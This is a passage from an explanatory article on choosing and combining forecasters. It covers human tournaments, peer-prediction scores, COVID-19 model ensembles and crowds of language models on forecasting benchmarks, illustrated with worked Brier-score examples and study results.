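GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of these events, which ended years before it was trained, so it could have marked down the reasoning behind wrong forecasts. To check, Karvetski and colleagues applied the weights learned from the tournament to a new experiment whose questions resolved in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for people, so memorized outcomes cannot explain most of the result.

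#### Are people better readers?

During the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some rationales for usefulness. Their average rating correlated only 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the model-based score on the same 5,190 rationales. The raters liked long rationales, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy, and they gave little weight to extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign of inaccuracy.

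The comparison was not quite fair, because GPT-4o was given the forecast probabilities and the human raters were not. The raters therefore could not check whether a rationale matched its forecast, one of the patterns most closely tied to accuracy. In the 2025 experiment, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than GPT-4o did (0.19 against 0.16) but were worse at identifying accurate people (0.33 against 0.46).

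### Compared with a real track record

Karvetski and colleagues also tested how well different signals predicted accuracy in the tournament's second, third and fourth seasons. They included only people who had at least five scored questions in the previous season and five rationales in the current one.

| Signal | Correlation with a person's accuracy over the season | Correlation with the accuracy of a single forecast |
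|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Making small updates | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Person's average rationale score | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Forecasts per question | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Older text analysis, averaged by person | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Length of rationales | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Score of the rationale for that forecast | – | 0.16 |

Last season's accuracy was clearly the best predictor of who would do well, but the rationale score predicted this about as well as a full season of data on how people updated their forecasts.

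The first column partly measures participation, because the researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they answered, and the model behind the average rationale score also used the number of questions. Active people tend to stay active, which probably helps explain why 0.70 is so far above the 0.38 that Atanasov and colleagues found among ordinary forecasters. The rationale score depends less on participation, since it reached 0.51 in the earlier analysis without the adjustment.

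### Keeping 20 or 10 forecasts out of 30

Karvetski and colleagues tested whether any of these signals could improve a crowd. They took the first 30 forecasts on each question, as long as they arrived within two weeks of its opening, and ranked them by one signal at a time. They then compared the Brier score of the mean forecast of the top 20 or top 10 with that of all 30, and did the same for the median.

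Ranking people worked better than ranking forecasts. The clearest gains came from keeping the people with the best accuracy in the previous season or the best average rationale scores. Ranking the 30 forecasts by their own rationales helped little, even though that score was the best predictor of a single forecast's accuracy. The correlation was only 0.16, so if accuracy rose steadily with the score, the top third of forecasts would be only about 0.17 standard deviations more accurate than the average forecast. Most of the actual difference in accuracy was among the lowest-scoring forecasts, so the score was useful for removing bad forecasts but not much use for ranking the others.

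Gains were also harder to find with the median, which was usually more accurate than the mean to begin with. Suppose five people give an event a 10, 15, 20, 25 and 90 percent chance, and it does not happen. The mean is 32 percent, with a Brier score of 0.102, and the median is 20 percent, with a score of 0.040. Without the fifth forecaster, both are 17.5 percent and score 0.031. Dropping the bad forecast improves the mean's score by about 0.07 but the median's by only about 0.01, because the median does not depend on how extreme that forecast was. The median loses this protection when many weak forecasters err in the same direction, since they shift it too.

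The test used no outcomes that a real organiser would lack, but each person's average rationale score covered the whole season, including rationales written after the question at hand. Someone selecting forecasters in the first weeks would have fewer rationales and a noisier ranking.

A rationale score may also become less useful once people know they are judged by it. The tournament's organizers randomly assigned some newcomers to training in probability, and those newcomers then wrote rationales with more facts and statistical reasoning. But over three seasons, their accuracy was almost identical to that of untrained newcomers. Forecasters could therefore learn to write rationales that score well without forecasting any better.

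### Agreement with other forecasters

Another approach uses only the forecasts. If judges make independent mistakes, the truth is the only thing that makes their answers alike, so those who agree most with the others are probably the most accurate. Suppose one judge is right on a fraction *a* of yes-or-no questions and another on a fraction *b*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

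*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If one judge is right 70 percent of the time, a second judge who is right 80 percent of the time will agree with the first on 62 percent of questions. A second judge who is right 60 percent of the time will agree on 54 percent, and one who guesses will agree on half.

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, by Juntao Wang, Yang Liu and Yiling Chen, turned this idea into a way of selecting a crowd. The simplest of their five scores treats a combined forecast as a stand-in for the outcome. If the combined forecasts for two events are 80 and 30 percent, a judge who said 90 and 20 gets an average squared gap of 0.01, and one who said 40 and 60 gets 0.125. If the stand-in is too high as often as too low, and its errors are unrelated to the judges' forecasts, the errors add the same amount to everyone's expected score and leave the ranking unchanged. Another score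 corrects for the stand-in's estimated error rate, and the other three measure how much more often two judges agree than they would by chance.

Wang, Liu and Chen tested the scores on 14 data sets with between 20 and 3,086 people each. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, three from a later IARPA contest called the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and seven from experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top tenth of the crowd, or of the top ten people if that was more.

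The rankings were much better than chance but far from perfect. About half of the people in the top 30 percent on one score were in the top 30 percent on all five. Of these, 60 percent were actually among the most accurate 30 percent, twice the share expected by chance.

The table shows average Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 2, where always saying 50 percent scores 0.5. The ranges cover the five scores. A "sharpened" average combines the forecasts as odds and pushes the result away from 50 percent. For example, if every forecast is 70 percent, the sharpened average is 84 percent.

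| Data sets | Everyone, plain average | Everyone, sharpened | Selected, plain average | Selected, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4) | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.082–0.088 | 0.066–0.069 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3) | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.158–0.175 | 0.146–0.169 |
| MIT experiments (7) | 0.410 | 0.526 | 0.321–0.344 | 0.375–0.422 |
| All 14 | 0.290 | 0.317 | 0.221–0.230 | 0.244–0.266 |

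Selection cut the plain average's score by 21 to 24 percent overall. But in the Good Judgment Project's data, sharpening the whole crowd's average did as well as selecting a tenth of the crowd. Selecting people and then sharpening their average reduced the score by a further 16 to 19 percent, which is a fairer estimate of what selection added there. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, sharpening the whole crowd's average was at least as good as any kind of selection. Forecasters in that competition had each answered fewer questions, about 28 to 37 on average, so their scores were less reliable.

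The method uses a large number of unscored answers instead of scored ones, so it works before any question resolves, but it still requires collecting everyone's answers. Wang, Liu and Chen left out anyone with fewer than 15 forecasts.

A simpler version works for yes-or-no decisions. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019), a study led by Ralf Kurvers, ranked people by how similar their decisions were to everyone else's and found that similarity predicted accuracy in breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and a general knowledge test. According to Therapy Toronto's *Study looks at who makes the most accurate decisions in expert groups?*, the data included skin cancer diagnoses by 40 Italian dermatologists, predictions by 90 Good Judgment forecasters and 100 people's answers about which of two American cities was larger. Kurvers explains that good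 experts tend to be good in similar ways, whereas poor ones are bad in very different ways.

### Tests and checks for consistency

An organiser can also screen newcomers by testing them before they forecast. Tests of reasoning predict forecasting accuracy to some extent, and Mark Himmelstein and colleagues described a general assessment, the Forecasting Proficiency Test, in a 2024 working paper. However, Karvetski and colleagues point out that someone has to administer a test separately, and that its value depends on whether performance on it carries over to the real task.

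Contradictions between a judge's probabilities can also reveal errors. Suppose someone gives a treaty a 70 percent chance of being signed and, asked separately, a 50 percent chance of not being signed. The answers add up to 120 percent, so they can't both be right. Taking 10 points off each gives 60 and 40 percent, which improves the combined Brier score by 0.02 whatever happens, from 0.34 to 0.32 if the treaty is signed and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it isn't. This guaranteed improvement grows with the size of the contradiction. In 2011, Guanchun Wang and three co-authors proposed a way of combining forecasts that relies on known logical links between questions.

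Consistency checks can identify careless judges but not skilled ones, because someone who answers 50 percent to everything is perfectly consistent. The checks also need logically related questions, which many surveys do not have.

### Choosing people who think differently

Bhatt and colleagues built small crowds of fantasy-soccer managers without measuring skill. Their program read about 4 million soccer-related tweets by the 2,786 managers, summarized each manager's tweets as a list of numbers, and sorted the managers into six groups with similar interests and writing styles. It then chose one manager from each group, favouring combinations whose members differed most from one another, and the six voted on a captain.

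These diverse crowds beat a random crowd of six in about 85 percent of simulated comparisons. On average, they outscored 93 percent of individual managers, while random crowds outscored 72 percent. In 58 percent of comparisons, they beat crowds drawn from the top tenth of managers by past results, though crowds from the top 2 percent did slightly better.

The gains may come partly from choosing the grouping in hindsight. Bhatt and colleagues tried several ways of grouping managers, kept the one whose crowds scored best over the 25 weeks, and then compared those crowds with random and expert crowds over the same weeks. Two managers from different groups also picked different captains only slightly more often than two from the same group (85 versus 81 percent of the time).

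Selecting for agreement and selecting for difference are compatible, because agreement is a sign of accuracy and difference guards against shared errors. Bhatt and colleagues got their best results by choosing diverse crowds from among the experts.

### When the crowd agrees on the wrong answer

Ranking by agreement fails when most people are wrong, because the best judges then disagree with the majority. In the earlier example of election forecasts, four questions in five are easy, and individuals are right on 88 percent of the easy questions and 34 percent of the hard ones. Suppose two judges are both right on 95 percent of the easy questions, but the first is right on 80 percent of the hard ones and the second on only 20 percent. Overall, the first is right 92 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. Yet if mistakes are independent, the first agrees with a typical member of the crowd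 on about 75 percent of questions and the second on 79 percent, so a ranking by agreement would drop the better judge first.

Budescu and Chen's contribution score rewards people who were right when the crowd was wrong. Without knowing the outcomes, we cannot tell them apart from people who disagreed with the crowd and were wrong.

Shared influences cause the same problem even on easier questions. Wang, Liu and Chen warn against using their scores when forecasters discuss the questions first, since people may then agree because they have copied one another. Selection by agreement did badly in one of the MIT data sets, where most of the 20 people chose the right answer on only 62 percent of questions. The plain average scored 0.473, while the ten people who agreed most with the others scored between 0.522 and 0.536, worse than answering 50 percent every time.

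Rationale scores and consistency checks can't correct a shared mistake, even though they don't directly reward agreement. If every forecaster reasons carefully from the same misleading polls, they will all have good rationales and consistent probabilities.

One possible remedy is to ask people what they expect others to say. Suppose forecasts average 60 percent, but people expected others to average 70. The gap suggests that some forecasters have a reason for doubt that they think others have missed. A method called minimal pivoting doubles the average forecast and subtracts the average expectation, which gives 50 percent here. On the seven MIT data sets, it was clearly better than the plain average on two but worse on three. Its mean score was 0.423, against 0.410 for the plain average.

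## Does it work when the forecasters are computer models?

Computer models can build much longer track records than people. An economist who answers a quarterly survey for twenty years makes about eighty forecasts of each kind, but a language model can answer thousands of questions in a short time. Longer records make small differences in skill easier to detect. Suppose two judges have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviations of 10 and 10.5. Ranking them on fifty past questions puts the better one first about 63 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for 1,000 questions.

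Selection still has two problems. A long record is a poor guide if a model's accuracy changes from month to month, as it often did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Models trained on similar data also tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging them removes less error.

### Disease forecasts

In April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting weekly forecasts of deaths, and later of cases, from teams in universities, companies and government. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention based its official forecasts on the hub's combined forecast. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that the hub first took a plain average of every model that supplied complete forecasts, then switched to the median in July 2020.

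Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) explain the switch from the mean to the median in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. Teams occasionally submitted extreme forecasts because of software errors, wrong assumptions or faulty data. The mean and the median scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean sometimes failed badly.

They also tested whether the hub could do better by keeping only the best recent models. Their method had four steps:

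1. Score every model on its forecasts over the previous 12 weeks. Each forecast is a set of levels, such as the number that deaths should stay below with 97.5 percent probability. If deaths exceed that level, the model pays 1.95 points for each death above it. If they stay below, it pays only 0.05 points for each death short of it. Lower scores are better.
2. Compare models on the forecasts they have in common, and keep the ten with the best relative scores.
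3. Weight each in proportion to exp(−θ × relative score). With θ = 0 the weights are equal. With θ = 5, a model that scores 0.8 counts 2.7 times as much as one that scores 1.0. The researchers reset θ every week to the value that had worked best recently.
4. Take the weighted median, or the weighted mean, of the ten models at each level.

Ray and colleagues chose this design using forecasts made up to April 2021, then tested it on new ones from May 2021 to March 2022. For deaths, the weighted median of the top ten beat the median of all models in nearly every week, and the hub adopted it in November 2021. For cases, it did worse on average than the median of all models.

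Deaths rise and fall after cases do, so a good model can predict a turn in deaths from case counts, and a few death models stayed accurate for long periods. Cases have no comparable early signal. The case models with the best records had often simply extended the recent trend, which works until the trend turns. In July 2021, only one model predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The method gave it more weight just as it became inaccurate. The same happened with another model during the Omicron wave of January 2022.

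Turnover in the top ten was similar for cases (31 models passed through it) and deaths (34), so it does not explain the difference. It mattered more whether the few models with the most weight stayed good. Ray and colleagues later checked whether limiting any one model's weight would have helped. For cases, a limit of 20 or 30 percent greatly improved the forecasts. A limit of 10 percent, which turns the method into a plain select crowd (an equally weighted median of the top ten), did not help for either cases or deaths. In the earlier development phase, plain select crowds generally beat the median of all models only when they kept just the top performers, while the weighted versions did about equally well regardless of how many models they included.

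The method also failed in Europe, where it did worse than the median of all models for both cases and deaths. The European hub collected forecasts for 32 countries from 48 models over a year, according to *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. But about half of the models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best overall left many countries with few forecasts to combine.

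Health agencies often revise their counts, and a model that looks accurate on the revised figures may have looked poor on the original ones. In these tests, Ray and colleagues ranked the models each week using only the figures available at the time. They warn that ranking on revised data can give selection a substantial advantage that no real forecaster would have.

Results for influenza were mixed too. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* compares weights based on recent accuracy with a plain median for forecasts of US hospital admissions. Over 14 weeks of the 2022–23 season, the best weighted median of national forecasts had 3 percent less error than the plain median, but every weighted mean had more error than the plain median. For individual states, all the weighted versions beat the plain median, by up to 13 percent. The largest gain came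 from the version that used only the last two weeks of results, and nobody could have known in advance that two weeks would work best.

### Can two weaker language models beat a stronger one?

The first studies of language-model crowds used every model's forecasts. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, combined forecasts of real events from twelve models and found the combined forecasts about as accurate as those of a human crowd in a forecasting tournament. In an earlier test, GPT-4 alone, one of the best models of the time, had done poorly against a similar human crowd.

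Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether a few weaker models can replace a stronger one. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts of open questions and scores them once the answers are known. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, so that the models in each group had answered at least 1,000 of the same yes-or-no questions. In every group, they set aside the best model, the one with the lowest Brier score, and formed all possible pairs from the rest, which gave 1,121 pairs across all groups.

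They used half of the questions to learn how to combine each pair and the other half to test it. Their most successful rule, learned linear pooling, multiplies each forecast by its own weight and adds the results. The weights cannot be negative but don't have to add up to one. Another rule does the same with the logarithms of the odds.

| How the pair was combined | Groups (of 16) in which some pair matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs (of 1,121) that did so | Pairs that matched or beat both of their members |
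|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pooling | 11 | 315 (28%) | 96% |
| Learned log-odds pooling | 8 | 84 (7%) | 91% |
| Plain average | 8 | 70 (6%) | 66% |

Peng and colleagues identified the winning pairs in hindsight. They set the weights using the training questions, but counted a group as a success if any of its pairs did well enough on the test questions. A group of 18 models contains 136 pairs of weaker models, so some will do well by luck. The 28 percent success rate is a better guide to what an arbitrary pair would achieve. Someone choosing in advance would pick the pair that did best on the training questions, and might beat that rate. The researchers also chose the strongest model by its score on the test questions, so its luck on those questions made it harder to beat.

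The learned weights do more than average the forecasts. In one group, the best pair gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large a weight of 0.23. If both models said 60 percent, the combined forecast would be 41 percent. The rule therefore also corrected a tendency to overestimate how often events happen, while the strongest model's forecasts were not corrected this way.

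This correction seems to explain many of the wins. In nine groups, the weights of the best linear pair added up to about 0.8 or less, and the pair matched or beat the strongest model in eight of them. In the other seven groups, the weights added up to roughly one, and the pair did so in only three. On the finance questions, which the researchers also analysed separately, the second model in one winning pair had a weight of zero. That pair's Brier score of 0.201, against 0.247 for the strongest model, came entirely from multiplying the other model's forecasts by 0.54.

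Peng and colleagues tested this explanation by recalibrating each weaker model separately, which stretches or shifts its probabilities to fit past outcomes. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the strongest model in seven groups, but the best pair in only two. Combining models thus added something beyond recalibration, although the researchers also had many more pairs than single models to choose from.

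Adding more models did not reliably help. With learned linear pooling, some trio matched or beat the strongest model in 12 groups, and some pool of four or five did so in 11. A group of 18 contains 680 trios of weaker models, which gave far more chances to succeed by luck but produced only one extra success.

The benefit also depended on the subject. Learned linear pairs matched or beat the strongest model in 82 percent of cases for finance but only 22 percent for politics. Beating the strongest models in finance required little skill, because their Brier scores were between 0.210 and 0.247, and some were barely better than always saying 50 percent.

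The experiment tests the best-member strategy by comparing small pools with the strongest single model. It does not show whether the pairs beat an average of all the models in their group.

### A tournament that one model won alone

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, reached a less favourable conclusion about combining models. They asked language models to predict which of 30 technology projects still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, would raise the most. Every model read the same summaries of about 500 words and compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. The researchers registered the predictions before the campaigns ended, so no model could have known the results.

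They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the actual order and about 0 if the predictions are worthless. They combined models by putting the models' scores on a common scale and averaging them.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini combined | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.74 |
| Top three models combined | 0.69 |
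| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best human combined | 0.67 |
| Best of three human investors | 0.45 |
| Predictions of 346 managers combined | 0.19 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model and the best of the 20, was more accurate than both the average of all 20 models and the average of the top three. Averages became less accurate as weaker models were added, so the select crowd of three beat the whole pool.

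The typical model was too far behind Gemini to help. According to Hogarth's formula for the validity of an average, if a second model's ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with Gemini's, adding it helps only if its own correlation with the results is above about 0.66. If the two rankings have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.54. The models' average correlation with the results was 0.51, so adding a typical one would have made the forecast worse in both cases.

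The successful pair is weak evidence for combining models. Its lead of 0.03 over Gemini was not statistically significant, and it was the only one of 253 possible pairs of forecasters, human or machine, to beat Gemini alone. Csaszar and colleagues found it by checking all the pairs after the results were in.

They also identified the best model in hindsight. When they repeated the tournament with 26 new projects, the models' accuracy rankings in the two samples had a correlation of only 0.54. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63, behind the 0.69 of a GPT-5 version that spends more time reasoning. GPT-5 Mini, the other half of the winning pair, fell from 0.71 to 0.49. Thirty projects are far too few to separate the leading models, even though each model made 870 comparisons, because those comparisons all concern the same 30 outcomes.

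### Choosing models that differ

Most organisers can afford only a limited number of forecasts per question. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked which models should supply them. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model that they had trained further on forecasting questions. They tried all 101 ways to divide five forecasts per question among these models, with no more than three from any one, on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems.

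The best division used two forecasts from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi K2.5. To measure how much each model mattered, Aitchison and colleagues excluded each one in turn and found the best division among the rest. They scored forecasts on a scale where a forecast of 50 percent earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100.

| Model banned | Points lost |
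|---|---|
| Grok 4 | About 1.7 |
| Specially trained model | About 0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Less than 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | Less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 was the third most accurate model by itself, but it was the hardest to replace. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other. Grok 4's forecasts were nearly as accurate but differed more from theirs. A ranking by track record would have missed Grok 4's value to the group, just as it would miss the difference between the two judges with equal Brier scores in Budescu and Chen's method.

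The gains are small. Raising a forecast from 80 to 81 percent earns about 1.8 points if the event happens, slightly more than the loss from banning Grok 4. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best division on the same 113 questions they used to measure its advantage. They regard the order of the models as more reliable than the exact sizes of the losses.

*Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to pick a diverse crowd of models before any question resolves. The researchers gave 25 language models the same set of unrelated tasks, grouped the models by how they reasoned, and selected one representative from each group. On two sets of questions about future events, a crowd of three representatives beat a vote of all 25 models, while using 88 percent fewer model calls and costing about 80 percent less.

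The three models were compared directly with the whole crowd, and they also outperformed random crowds of the same size. But choosing the models that differed most from one another did not consistently help. A model may be unusual because it reasons badly, whereas a representative one shares its approach with several others.

### Averaging a model with itself

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an organiser can also build a crowd by running one model many times. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Bridgewater, an investment firm, in which several copies of a model search the news independently. Single runs were unstable because one copy might miss an important article, start from the wrong base rate or reach an odd conclusion by chance. Averaging the runs made the forecasts more accurate.

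The plain average of the forecasts was hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues asked a language model to read all the forecasts and judge their merits, its answer was substantially less accurate than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They did better with a supervising model that looked for disagreements between the runs and searched for facts to settle them. The system then moves its forecasts further from 50 percent, since the models tended to be too cautious.

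Repeated runs helped much less in the Kickstarter tournament. Csaszar and colleagues ran four models ten times each on the second set of projects. Three improved slightly, by 0.02 to 0.07, but Llama 3.1-8b, a small model made by Meta, fell from 0.46 to 0.30, and the average change was about zero. This is probably because every run in the tournament read the same summary, while the copies in Bridgewater's system could find different articles. If the runs' errors have a correlation of 0.9, ten runs are equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones.

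### Why the results point in opposite directions

The condition for adding a judge to an average explains most of these differences. Part of the error in any event forecast is luck. If an event has a 70 percent chance, even a forecaster who says 70 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.21. This part is the same for every model, so it cancels out of the condition, which then depends on how far each model's forecast is from the true probability.

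Suppose the best model is typically 10 points from the true probability. The next table shows how inaccurate a second model can be and still be useful. The learned weights here add up to one, so they do not include the correction that helped many of Peng's pairs.

| Correlation between the two models' errors | Largest useful error with equal weights | Largest useful error with the best possible weights |
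|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13.8 points | 25 points |
| 0.8 | 11.1 points | 12.5 points |

When models' errors are highly correlated, adding a weaker model to an equally weighted average rarely helps. In the Kickstarter tournament, the models read identical summaries, many were well behind the leader, and all were weighted equally, so adding them usually made the average worse. Peng and colleagues let the weights vary, which lets a weaker model contribute without making the forecast much worse. This is one reason learned linear pooling produced more than four times as many successful pairs as the plain average.

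Aitchison and colleagues' five models were within a few points of one another in accuracy. When accuracy is that similar, a model's value depends mainly on whether its errors differ from the others'. The COVID-19 case forecasts failed for a different reason. The condition concerns errors on the next question, and past errors predicted those poorly when the epidemic changed direction.

A forecaster that is less accurate than the others can still be worth keeping if it uses different information. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. It was slightly less accurate than the market prices, but combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.
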